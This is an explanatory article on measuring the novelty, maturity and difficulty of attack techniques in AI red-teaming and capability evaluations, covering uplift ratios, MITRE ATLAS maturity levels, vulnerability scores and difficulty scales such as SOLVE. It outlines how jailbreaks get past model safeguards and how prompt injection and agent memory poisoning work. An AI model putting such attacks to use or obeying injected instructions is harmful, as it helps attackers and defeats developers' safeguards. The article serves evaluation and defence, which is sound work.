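# How AI red-teaming and capability evaluations should account for the novelty and maturity of attack techniques

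## What novelty and maturity mean when an AI system is tested

AI developers, government institutes and outside researchers test AI models to see how much they could help someone do harm, such as breaking into a company's network or trying to make a biological weapon. The results depend partly on the age of the methods involved. An attack technique is a repeatable way of achieving a harmful or unauthorised result, against an AI system or another target. Its novelty is how far it departs from what people knew and could use at a stated date. Its maturity is how far it has moved from first demonstration to routine use by real attackers. A technique can stop being novel within a day of being published, but it may take years to come into routine use, or never do so.

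Many developers have committed to act on the results of such tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These policies link dangerous capability levels to required safeguards, so a judgement that a model adds little danger can determine which safeguards it has when it is released.

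### What evaluators test

A capability evaluation tests which harmful or risky tasks a model can perform or help with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the AI developers that belong to this industry body. One of its examples is a set of virology troubleshooting questions on which evaluators compare a model with medical professionals. A model that refuses to answer such questions may still be able to, so good practice among developers includes keeping versions of a model with fewer safety restrictions for assessment only.

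A safeguard evaluation tests a model's refusals by measuring how hard it is to get help that the developer means to block. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a possible evaluation in which experts write a representative set of harmful requests and testers try to get the model to fulfil them. Each tester's results are plotted as a curve relating the time spent evading the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

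Those testers are red-teaming, which means that people or programs act as attackers to find failures. A team that spends two weeks trying to make a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's address is also red-teaming. Evaluators use this method to learn both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user whose request for malicious software is refused might reword it until the model complies. Many jailbreaks unblock only one kind of answer, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts universal jailbreaks in the most worrying category.

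### How much the model adds

A model may be capable of something dangerous and still make little difference, because an attacker could have managed without it. Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with the model than with a stated baseline, which is the tools, information and other AI models the attacker is assumed to have already. If a novice can plan three steps of a ten-step attack with a search engine, and six with the model's help, the search engine is the baseline and the uplift is three steps.

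*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes expressing harmful uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is how well people perform with the model and H is how well they perform with conventional tools alone. The novice above has a ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 means that the model adds nothing. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, H is zero and the ratio has no finite value. The paper treats that case as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

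*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Researchers who study human performance also use it for any measurable gain from AI, whether or not the gain relates to harm. Here "uplift" means help towards harm, and an evaluation may find none.

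### Two things that can be new or old

A jailbreak is a technique used against an AI model, and it unlocks help with a second technique, used against a target such as a server, a company or a population. Each technique has its own age, and their ages affect the danger in opposite ways.

In a hypothetical case, a company offers a coding model over the internet, and a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes the model help people break into a certain type of web server. Ten people know the jailbreak. With ordinary tools, 2 of every 100 people who attempt the break-in succeed. With the jailbroken model, 40 succeed, so the uplift ratio is 20 and the model adds 38 successes per 100 attempts.

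Suppose that someone posts the jailbreak on a public forum and a thousand would-be attackers pick it up. The model does for each of them exactly what it did before, but a hundred times as many people can now get that help. Suppose instead that the jailbreak stays secret and someone releases a free program that automates the break-in. Now 38 people in a hundred succeed without the model and 40 with it. The ratio drops to about 1.05, and the model adds 2 successes per hundred attempts. If everyone who knows the jailbreak tries the break-in once, the model is responsible for this many extra successes:

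| | No public tool does the break-in | A free program automates the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people know the jailbreak | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| A thousand people know the jailbreak | 380 | 20 |

Real attackers would not behave as uniformly as the table assumes, but it shows that an evaluator who treats both developments simply as "now publicly known" will misjudge whether one of them raises or lowers the harm the model adds. The two kinds of maturity also don't cancel out. In this case, the model adds more harm when both techniques are old (20) than when both are new (3.8), because the jailbreak spread by a larger factor than the uplift shrank. Other numbers could reverse this result.

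The free program also leaves the world worse off, since people without the model now succeed 38 times in a hundred, up from 2. But the model's own contribution has fallen. Bengio and colleagues call this contribution marginal risk, the risk that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

Security researchers described the effect of publicity long before anyone jailbroke a language model. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Bruce Schneier (2001) used the term "Window of Exposure" to describe how the danger from a software flaw changes over its lifetime. The danger rises when someone discovers the flaw and again as the news spreads. It rises by orders of magnitude once someone writes a tool that exploits the flaw automatically, because anyone can then carry out the attack, regardless of skill. A jailbreak that people can copy and paste is a tool of this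 kind. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks includes both effects. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while help that existing tools already give scores nothing for capability gain. The draft therefore rates help with finding one historical flaw, Log4Shell, differently at different dates.

Publicity also brings repairs, which is an objection to calling the public jailbreak more dangerous than the secret one. Schneier held that publishing software flaws had on the whole helped much more than it hurt, because vendors left to themselves had let secret flaws go unfixed for years. He added that attackers had sometimes known of a flaw for months or years before the vendor did, so an undisclosed flaw may already be in use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also change the safeguards for every user at once, whereas a software patch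 has to reach each machine. However, Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. The public jailbreak is therefore the more dangerous one only while it still works, and how long that is depends on the developer.

### Novelty, difficulty, effort and severity

An attack's novelty is distinct from its difficulty, effort and severity, though it is easy to read these qualities into a new attack. Difficulty is the skill and knowledge the attack requires. Effort is the time, money and equipment it takes. A jailbreak that needs hundreds of tedious retries takes effort but is not difficult. Severity is how bad the harm is if the attack works. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Difficulty and effort affect the probability but not the severity.

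A new attack can be easy to carry out. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) presents an attack on a car's control systems and rates it using a method from the car industry's security standard. The method adds up scores for time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. The attack needs at most a week, public information, a laptop and someone who is proficient but not necessarily an expert. A low total means that the attack takes little effort and is therefore highly feasible. The attack's impact is rated separately.

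An attack can be hard to carry out even when the method is old and publicly known. Biological weapons are not a new idea, but according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors who use AI mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and their lack of expertise and the physical work still hold them back.

A new technique is not necessarily harmful. A new way of making a model reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions its developer gives it, is a real bypass, but Anthropic does not count it as a cybersecurity risk and publishes those instructions itself. An old trick for making a chatbot swear is mature and equally harmless. Some bypasses reach only what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which consists of probably innocent requests that its filters block as a precaution. A red team that reports one of these has beaten the filter without reaching the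 behaviour it is meant to stop.

Novelty does change the effort an attack takes, and the change can be abrupt. Development effort is the one-off work of finding an attack and making it work for the first time, while reproduction effort is what each later user needs once the method is known. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes this gap for attacks on car electronics, where the first attacker needs weeks or months to study a component and a follower needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. On the scale it uses, an attack that takes up to six months scores 17 for elapsed time, and one that takes up to a month scores 4. Publication can therefore move an attack from 17 to 4 without changing the harm it does or the equipment it needs.

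Anthropic distinguishes expertise in the harmful field from skill at using language models. One jailbreak may require a very practised prompter but produce only beginner-level material, while another may work for anyone on the first attempt and speed up specialists' work.

### The decisions an evaluator has to make

To give a technique the right amount of credit, an evaluator has to answer seven questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

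1. How mature is each technique, and on what date? An undated record goes stale without anyone noticing. AISI lists new methods of drawing out capabilities or getting round safeguards among the outside developments that can change what users get from a model, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time.

2. How difficult was the task that the model carried out? Without a separate score, unfamiliarity passes for difficulty. The model then gets too much credit for an attack that is new and easy, and too little for one that is well known and hard.

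3. How much effort did it take to break the safeguards, and whose effort was it? From a single figure, readers may take the months that a red team spent on finding a jailbreak for the cost that every later user will face.

4. Which attacker does the evaluation have in mind, and what does that attacker already have? Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely measure what motivated people could do with conventional tools such as web search. Such a report leaves the uplift unmeasured. A baseline for an unnamed attacker is not much better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* expects state actors to gain less in proportion than others, because they can already do so much, but warns that a modest gain in their hands could matter more in absolute terms.

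5. When does a technique become so common that help with it stops counting as uplift? Evaluators who settle this after seeing the results can always find that a technique became common just as the model got good at it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, calls for measurable criteria before data collection for this reason. It also expects scoring rules and thresholds to need recalibration as baseline capabilities improve, so evaluators need a date for revising the rule as well as the rule.

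6. How serious is a newly reported jailbreak? If developers and governments have no common scale, neither side knows which findings are urgent, a gap that Anthropic pointed out after a reported bypass of its Claude Fable 5 model preceded US export controls in June 2026.

7. How far does the result depend on the cut-off, the date or rule that decides which tools and techniques belong to the baseline? In the invented case, the same model with the same jailbreak has an uplift ratio of 20 on the day before the free program appears and about 1.05 once attackers have it. An evaluator who reports only one of those figures is presenting a choice of date as a property of the model.

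## Recording how widely an attack technique is known and used

Calling an attack technique "well known" can mean that a paper describes it, that someone has published working code for it, or that criminals regularly use it. The evaluator should record which of these is true, along with the date and the evidence. Public catalogues already hold much of this information. Most of them are made for defenders deciding what to fix first, which affects how their makers treat missing evidence.

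### Levels for a whole technique

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Its older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers attacks on ordinary computers and networks. In September 2025 MITRE added a maturity field to the ATLAS data. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use and sets three levels:

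- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red-team exercise or demonstration has shown that it is effective on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor, meaning a real attacker, has used it in a real-world incident.

To assign a level, an evaluator looks for the strongest evidence available on the chosen date. A paper with reproducible results is enough for "feasible". For "demonstrated", the evaluator must also check whether the target resembled a product that people use, with its normal permissions and safeguards switched on. "Realized" depends on who carried out the attack. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announces an analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The notice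 assigns no maturity levels, and the word "incident" does not establish who carried out an attack. If a researcher staged it to prove a point, it supports "demonstrated" at most.

ATLAS puts a technique in its top level after a single incident, so it does not separate a technique that one group tried once from one that hundreds of groups use. An evaluator who wants to know about routine use also needs a count of attackers. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026), a study of attacks on the health sector, counts the threat entities that use each of 333 ATT&CK techniques. Its top tier includes every technique with ten or more users, and its middle tier covers those with three to nine. However, a technique with only six users also enters the top tier if defenders have few sources of data for detecting it. That rule makes sense for a hospital deciding what to monitor, but it mixes difficulty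 of detection with maturity, so an evaluator can use the counts without the tiers.

The catalogue is growing quickly. The September 2025 release held 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS* puts the May 2026 release at roughly 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques, and advises readers to cite a release rather than a fixed number. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and added a filter for technique maturity. Neither that post nor the September 2025 notice gives the number of techniques at each maturity level. An evaluator can count them in the data file, which MITRE (2026) labels by release, and should report the release number with the count.

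### Measures for a single vulnerability

The record of an attack needs one entry for the technique, which is a way of attacking, and another for the vulnerability, which is a specific flaw in one product. Suppose a model under test breaks into a server by typing database commands into a web form, exploiting a zero-day, a flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it. The technique is decades old even though the vulnerability is new. An evaluator who records only the technique will conclude that the model did nothing unusual, while one who records only the vulnerability may credit the model with inventing an attack.

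Three widely used measures describe individual vulnerabilities and rely on CVE numbers, the identifiers that the security industry gives to publicly listed flaws.

FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, manages the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) includes a metric called Exploit Maturity, which can lower the score when there is little sign of attack. "Unreported" means that the assessor knows of no public exploit code, attempted attacks or tools that simplify an attack. "Proof-of-Concept" means that exploit code is public but the assessor knows of no attempts or simplifying tools. "Attacked" means that someone has reported an attempt, successful or not, or that a public or private toolkit makes the attack easier, so a flaw can get this label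 before any attack has taken place.

CVSS scores don't account for the work of discovering a vulnerability, because assessors must assume that the attacker already has perfect knowledge of it. This omission matters a great deal when the attacker is an AI model. If a model finds a zero-day, an evaluator has to credit that discovery separately.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) shows a vulnerability that scored 0.00018 on 19 April 2026, or about one chance in 5,600. The statistical model is trained on signals such as exploit databases, code repositories and threat reports. Its fifth version, which its developers announced for 15 June 2026, scores more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports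 that the new version scored 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above harmless ones, up from 0.514 for the previous version. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Empirical Security helped create EPSS and ran this test itself. EPSS cannot score a flaw that an AI model has just found, because the flaw would have no CVE number.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and a clear remedy such as a vendor's patch. This is the strictest of the three measures, since working exploit code alone does not qualify a flaw. The catalogue also omits exploited flaws that lack a CVE number or a clear remedy.

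| Measure | Describes | What it records | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS technique maturity | A technique against AI systems | The strongest kind of evidence so far | A new ATLAS release |
| CVSS Exploit Maturity | One vulnerability | Known exploit code, tools and attempted attacks | A reassessment by the organisation using the score |
| EPSS | One vulnerability | The estimated chance of exploitation in the next 30 days | A daily recalculation |
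| CISA's catalogue | One vulnerability | Confirmed exploitation | A new entry by CISA |

An exploited vulnerability can serve as evidence about a technique. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, for example, moves a technique to its top tier if the technique is linked to a flaw in CISA's catalogue that ransomware groups have used. Such a link shows that attackers used the technique against the affected product, but not that they can use it against others.

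Jailbreaks fit these measures poorly. A wording that gets past one model's filters does not normally receive a CVE number, so measuring how far it has spread requires a separate scale. That scale belongs with the rating of reported jailbreaks.

### How soon exploit code appears

A technique can move up a level within days, so an evaluator needs to know roughly how fast this usually happens. *SECSCORE* (Santana, Cogo and Oliveira de Sá, 2024) measured the speed of one step, from the listing of a vulnerability to the publication of code that exploits it. It combined three public databases to obtain 27,432 vulnerabilities from 2001 to 2022, each with a CVE number, a severity score and a published exploit. It then counted the weeks from each CVE date to the exploit date, with a negative number if the exploit came first.

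They then fitted a curve to these intervals. The curve, an asymmetric Laplace distribution, has one peak and two tails that can fall away at different speeds. F(t) is the share of the exploits that have appeared by t weeks after the CVE date:

F(t) = κ² / (1 + κ²) × e^((t − μ) / (κλ)), when t ≤ μ

F(t) = 1 − 1 / (1 + κ²) × e^(−κ(t − μ) / λ), when t > μ

Here μ is the position of the peak, λ is the spread in weeks and κ is the asymmetry. The paper prints λ as a multiplier in both exponents, but with its own fitted values that would put almost every exploit between one and three days before the CVE date. The values make sense only if λ is a divisor. For the whole dataset they are μ = −0.29, λ = 21.8 and κ = 0.91. Put into the formula, the fitted values for the whole dataset and for two types of vulnerability give these shares:

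| Weeks after the CVE date | All vulnerabilities | Web applications | Remote attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 55% | 36% |
| 4 | 54% | 66% | 41% |
| 26 | 82% | 93% | 62% |
| 52 | 94% | 99% | 78% |

Nearly half of the exploits were public by the day the vulnerability was listed. The timing also varies greatly by type of target, and the overall figures lean towards web applications, the faster group, because they make up 60% of the dataset.

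SecScore uses the curve to adjust a CVSS score over time. In CVSS 3.1, the exploit maturity factor runs from 0.91, if no exploit is known, to 1. SecScore replaces it with 0.91 + 0.09 × F(t). With the values for the whole dataset, a vulnerability rated 7.5 would start at about 7.13 on its CVE date and reach 7.46 a year later. If an exploit appears sooner, the factor immediately becomes 1. Santana and colleagues illustrate the method with nine vulnerabilities whose exploits appeared in the order the scores suggested. They chose the nine as examples, so the result does not show how often the method gets the order right.

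The bigger problem for an evaluator is that every vulnerability in the dataset has a published exploit, so the curve shows only how soon an exploit appears when one does. Most vulnerabilities never get a published exploit. Santana and colleagues cite a finding by Householder and colleagues (2020) that only about 4% have public exploit code within a year of publication. Reading the table's 94% as the chance that any given vulnerability has exploit code after a year would overstate that chance more than twentyfold.

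Householder and colleagues also found that when exploit code does appear, it is typically published within two days. SecScore's curve is much slower. The starting date may explain part of the difference. The SecScore paper describes its CVE date as the date of assignment in one place and the date of publication in another, and an organisation can reserve a CVE number months before publishing the details.

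These intervals also come from a period before attackers could use today's AI models to write exploits, and they are based on when code was published rather than when the first attack occurred, so a 2026 evaluation should not use them as the current speed. Mertens gives figures for volume, with more than 40,000 new CVE numbers, or about 110 a day, in 2024, the last year in his totals. He puts the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit at 5 to 7%. EPSS gives a current likelihood of exploitation, but it does not measure delay either. An evaluator who needs a current delay has to find the dates of disclosure, first public code and first observed attack for each of a set of recent vulnerabilities. CISA's catalogue helps only partly, because it gives the date the agency added each entry, and the first attack may have come much earlier.

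### How records go wrong

Because attackers exploit so few published vulnerabilities, evaluators should not assume that a published technique is usable. A published flaw may affect software that hardly anyone runs, or the attack may work only under conditions that rarely occur outside a laboratory. Empirical Security points out that fixing every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more can require an organisation to act on more than half of all those published, although attackers exploit only a small fraction of them. Similarly, an evaluator should move a technique from "feasible" to "realized" only on evidence that someone has used it, not because a paper about it has attracted attention.

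A technique missing from public reports may still be in use, because the companies that track attackers see different parts of their activity. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources of statistics on attack techniques and found that a third of the techniques in ATT&CK appeared in none of them during the study period. Those techniques may be rare, hard to detect, or too ordinary for anyone to report. AI developers can see some use that these sources miss. Anthropic studied 832 accounts and found that they had used AI models for all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics, the broad stages of an attack, and for 482 sub-techniques. This is direct evidence of use, but it covers only attackers who used AI and whose accounts were in the study.

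An evaluator may have to record a technique's maturity when nobody knows it. FIRST's CVSS makes the cautious choice for a defender. If reliable information about exploit maturity is missing, it treats the vulnerability as "Attacked", which gives it the highest score.

When evidence is missing about how widely a technique is known or used, assuming that attackers already have it is cautious only if the technique is a jailbreak. If it is the harmful technique that the jailbreak unlocks, the same assumption makes the model look safer. It is better for an AI evaluator to record "unknown" and calculate the result twice, once treating the technique as common and once as rare.

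Exploit maturity ratings in CVSS records can stay at the default, "Not Defined", for years. Santana and colleagues looked at these ratings in VulDB, a vulnerability database, for each year's new entries from 2000 to 2023. The share marked "Not Defined" fell below 90% only among entries at least seven years old, and below half only among those at least fifteen years old. FIRST recommends updating exploit maturity information as often as possible and automating its use in the assessment.

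The record of how widely a technique is used may also need to be revised downwards. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) describes a report by Picus Labs, a security company, that analysed more than 1.1 million malicious files from 2025. The report found a 38% decline in the encryption of victims' data, the technique behind most ransomware. This figure comes from a vendor and is based on a sample of malicious files, not of attacks. If the decline is real, attackers are using the technique less but still know how to use it. An evaluator should therefore record current use separately from the highest level of evidence the technique has ever reached, because current use can fall without changing that level. Which of these measures should determine when help with a technique stops counting as uplift is a separate question.

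A label can also be too broad. Prompt injection means placing instructions where an AI model will read and act on them. PromptRiskDB, a website that displays ATLAS data, lists the whole technique as "realized", the highest maturity level. The entry covers instructions that the attacker types in directly, instructions hidden in a document or web page, and instructions that take effect only when a particular event occurs. MITRE added this last variant, which it calls "Triggered", in September 2025. A red team that uses a triggered injection and looks up "prompt injection" will find "realized", even though most of the evidence for that level may concern the older variants. The evaluator should record the narrowest description that fits the attack and look for evidence about that variant.

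### One technique at three dates

Memory poisoning shows how the record of a technique's use can change. Some AI agents store notes from one session and use them in the next. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or harmful content into those notes to influence what the agent does later. MITRE added the technique to its ATLAS catalogue in September 2025, as one of two forms of "AI Agent Context Poisoning". *MITRE ATLAS*, a wiki entry on the catalogue, reports that Microsoft confirmed the technique's use in the wild in February 2026.

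| Date of the record | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | MITRE lists the technique as new; its notice gives no level for it | Feasible, at least |
| 28 February 2026 | A wiki reports that Microsoft has confirmed real use | Realized, subject to a check of Microsoft's own report |
| 7 October 2026 | No later evidence on file | Realized; routine use not established |

The first entry is deliberately low. Inclusion in ATLAS implies that someone has shown the technique to work, since "feasible" is the lowest level. To write "demonstrated", the evaluator would need a named test on a realistic agent. The second entry can skip that level because a real incident is stronger evidence than a demonstration, but a wiki is a weak source for such a change. Microsoft's report should show who used the technique, against which product, and whether it worked.

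By October 2026 the technique has been in the catalogue for more than a year, but age alone does not justify calling it common. The evaluator would need reports of several unrelated attackers using it, and should search for them before the next evaluation that depends on the answer. The February report does not cover the other form of context poisoning, which affects a single conversation thread, so that form keeps the level its own evidence supports.

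The second date is when the evidence became public, and attackers may have started using the technique earlier. If Microsoft's report traced the first use back to August 2025, the September entry would have been wrong, though reasonable given the evidence at the time. The evaluator should then add the date of first use and keep the original entry, so that anyone rereading an evaluation from December 2025 can see both what its evaluators knew and what attackers were already doing.

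## Scoring the difficulty of attacks a model carries out

A maturity record does not show how much skill an attack took, so an evaluator has to score difficulty separately. Most of the tests used for this are capture-the-flag challenges, in which competitors break into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a secret string called the flag. Evaluators can ask an expert how hard a challenge is, look up how quickly teams solved it in a competition, or time professionals as they work on it.

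### Expert labels and competition results

An expert's difficulty label takes little effort to produce, but it is hard to compare with another expert's. In NYU CTF Bench, a set of challenges from a university competition, the challenge writers assigned between 1 and 500 points for difficulty before any competitor had tried them. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, judged one of the top-rated NYU challenges to be about as hard as a challenge from another contest that the fastest team solved in 45 minutes. The hardest challenge in their own collection took the fastest team nearly 25 hours.

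Some expert scales define difficulty by the tools an attacker would need. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) gives a vulnerability a detection score of 2 if an automated scanner finds it, 3 if simple manual checks using information from a web search are enough, and 4 if the attacker needs public security tools or more demanding manual work. It scores carrying out the attack in a similar way. Such a scale is easy to apply consistently, but its difficulty scores also depend on the maturity of the attack technique. If a flaw used to need long manual work and someone publishes a working exploit for it, the flaw's score can fall although the flaw has not changed. An evaluator who uses this scale to compare models tested a year apart has to score every flaw as of the same date.

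Competition results can be used to measure difficulty instead of relying on opinion. Cybench contains 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues rate each challenge by its first solve time, the time the first successful team took, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, this measure predicted surprisingly well which challenges models could solve. Between them, the eight models tested solved 73% of the challenges with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, and none solved a challenge with a longer first solve time without guidance.

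*Introducing SOLVE* (2025), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous cyber capabilities, lists several reasons for caution about first solve times. Teams choose which challenge to attempt first, so an easy challenge worth few points can sit untouched for hours. Teams in different time zones start at different hours. The recorded time may also include a slow computation that runs after the team has worked out the answer. And because competitions attract teams of different strength, a challenge that took 50 minutes in one contest may be easier than one that took 20 minutes in another. When GPT-4o, given guidance, solved a challenge with a first solve time of 52 minutes, Zhang and colleagues warned against comparing that result directly with the 11-minute results because the challenge came from a different competition.

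### Timing people at work

A first solve time also belongs to the fastest team in the contest, and teams can split up the work. It says little about how long one ordinary professional would need, which is what several researchers now use as their scale. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, put tasks from five benchmarks in order of estimated human time, from half a second to 25 hours. He then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures and found the task length at which it succeeds half the time, known as its time horizon. A simple curve of this kind is

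P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 6 minutes and b is 1, the model solves half of the 6-minute tasks, a third of the 12-minute tasks and 9% of the one-hour tasks.

Peters found a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a much longer one for 2026, from Lyptus Research, a non-profit that Peters helped to form. With a budget of two million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that would take human experts roughly three hours. Lyptus estimates that the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

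These figures are inconsistent as a record of progress. Going from 6 minutes to three hours is a thirtyfold increase, or nearly five doublings, which would take 28 months at that pace. A single year would account for a factor of about 4.3, leaving a factor of seven unexplained. The way the researchers obtained the human times probably explains part of the gap. Peters had estimated times for other challenges mainly from first solve times, and he agreed with a commenter that this could have made his horizons too short. The later work drew on a study with ten professional practitioners, as Peters reports in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, a page about the grant that funded him. The test conditions also differed. Peters (2025) says in *Extending cyber task horizons* that the models in the first study had only one attempt at each task. Evaluators should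 therefore compare horizons only if the human times were obtained by the same method.

Some published solve times measure elapsed time rather than work. *AIRTBench* (2025), a test of how well models attack other AI systems, gives average human solve times of up to 2,439.9 hours. That is more than a hundred days of work without sleep, so the figure almost certainly includes time when participants had the challenge open but were doing something else. The hours testers spend getting past a model's safeguards are a separate measure, because they reflect how strong the safeguards are, not how difficult the attack is.

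### How SOLVE builds a score

Timing professionals as they attempt a challenge is expensive, and a new challenge has no competition results. Irregular designed SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits) to make expert judgement more comparable without asking people to attempt the challenge. Someone who already knows the solution answers a fixed set of questions about four components, and each component gets a score from 0 to 10.

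| Component | What the scorer judges |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable, complex and long the code is, and how much of it an attacker can reach |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaws are, how many types there are, and how widely the code that causes them is spread |
| Exploit development | How hard the exploit is to write and deliver, and how many techniques it combines |
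| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge, such as cryptography, the solution needs beyond ordinary security skills |

SOLVE combines the four scores with a "smooth maximum", which stays close to the highest score. An average would understate the obstacle that stops most people. For example, if a flaw is extremely hard to find but trivial to exploit, only someone who can find it will succeed.

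Irregular gives the formula with the system's 2026 extension, SOLVE+, and an earlier notice from Irregular says that the extension aggregates scores in the same way as the original. For n scores c₁ to cₙ,

score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1))

Each additional point on the scale multiplies a component's weight in the sum by e, or about 2.7. A component that scores zero adds e⁰, or 1, to the sum, and the subtraction removes it, so a challenge with one component at 5 and three at 0 scores exactly 5.

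The result falls into one of four bands, which resemble those that CVSS uses for severity:

| SOLVE score | Band | Who can usually solve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–3.9 | Easy | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | An experienced researcher |
| 7.0–8.9 | Hard | An expert |
| 9.0–10.0 | Expert | Someone with top research skills |

### Scoring one challenge

MOTP, a challenge in Cybench, shows how the components combine. The solver receives the source code of a small website that asks for a username, a password and one-time codes. One file reveals the username and password, and a programming error in the check on the one-time codes lets a wrong value pass. The component scores here are illustrative judgements. A real scorer would derive them from the tables and weights in Irregular's specification.

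| Component | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code analysis | 1 | The site consists of a few readable files |
| Vulnerability discovery | 3 | One flaw is in plain view and the other is easy to overlook |
| Exploit development | 2 | The attacker has to combine the leaked login with a specially chosen value |
| Expert knowledge | 1 | The solver needs to know how one programming language compares values |

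The sum is 2.7 + 20.1 + 7.4 + 2.7 − 3 = 29.9, and its natural logarithm is 3.4. MOTP is therefore an easy challenge by these judgements, and most of its score comes from finding the flaws. An average would have given 1.75.

A second scorer might think the programming error harder to spot and give vulnerability discovery a 4, which would bring the total to 4.2, in the medium band. This one-point disagreement on one component changes the description of the solver from a newcomer to an experienced researcher, so an evaluator should publish the component scores as well as the band. Hints in the instructions matter just as much. If they tell the model where the error is, discovery might drop to 1 and the total to 2.5.

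The formula would give 11.4 for four components at 10, but SOLVE scores stop at 10, so the original system must cap or rescale the highest results.

### How well SOLVE predicted a competition

Irregular tested SOLVE on 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It compared each challenge's SOLVE score with the challenge author's stated difficulty, the number of teams that solved it, and the first solve time, using logarithmic scales for the last two. R² is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.

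| Measure compared with the SOLVE score | R² |
|---|---|
| Authors' stated difficulty | 0.79 |
| Number of teams that solved the challenge | 0.83 |
| First solve time | 0.72 |

SOLVE did well relative to the R² of 0.88 between the number of solving teams and the first solve time. Irregular treats that figure as a practical ceiling, because a score can hardly be expected to predict either result better than they predict each other.

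The evidence is still thin. Irregular chose the 16 challenges itself, scored them after the competition and had the organisers' statistics, so a trial with outside scorers who have not seen the results would be stronger evidence. Three challenges were clear outliers. For challenges about working out what a compiled program does, the scorers entered zero for vulnerability discovery because the component does not apply, and this sometimes produced odd totals. Irregular also considers SOLVE only about as good a predictor as the authors' own labels. SOLVE's advantage is that it shows where the difficulty lies and puts challenges from different sources on one scale.

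Version 0.5 of SOLVE covers only challenges in which the solver can read the code, and scorers must study each challenge closely before scoring it. Irregular acknowledges that the criteria are subjective and that experts may score the same vulnerability differently.

### Scoring a whole operation

Finding and exploiting a flaw is often only part of an attack. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* (2026) keeps vulnerability research and exploit development as capabilities to score, and adds reconnaissance, operational security (staying hidden), social engineering (deceiving people) and planning. An evaluator divides an operation into steps and scores each step for every capability except planning, which gets one score for the whole operation. The evaluator then uses the formula above to combine the capability scores within each step, uses it again to combine the step scores, and adds a fifth of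 the planning score.

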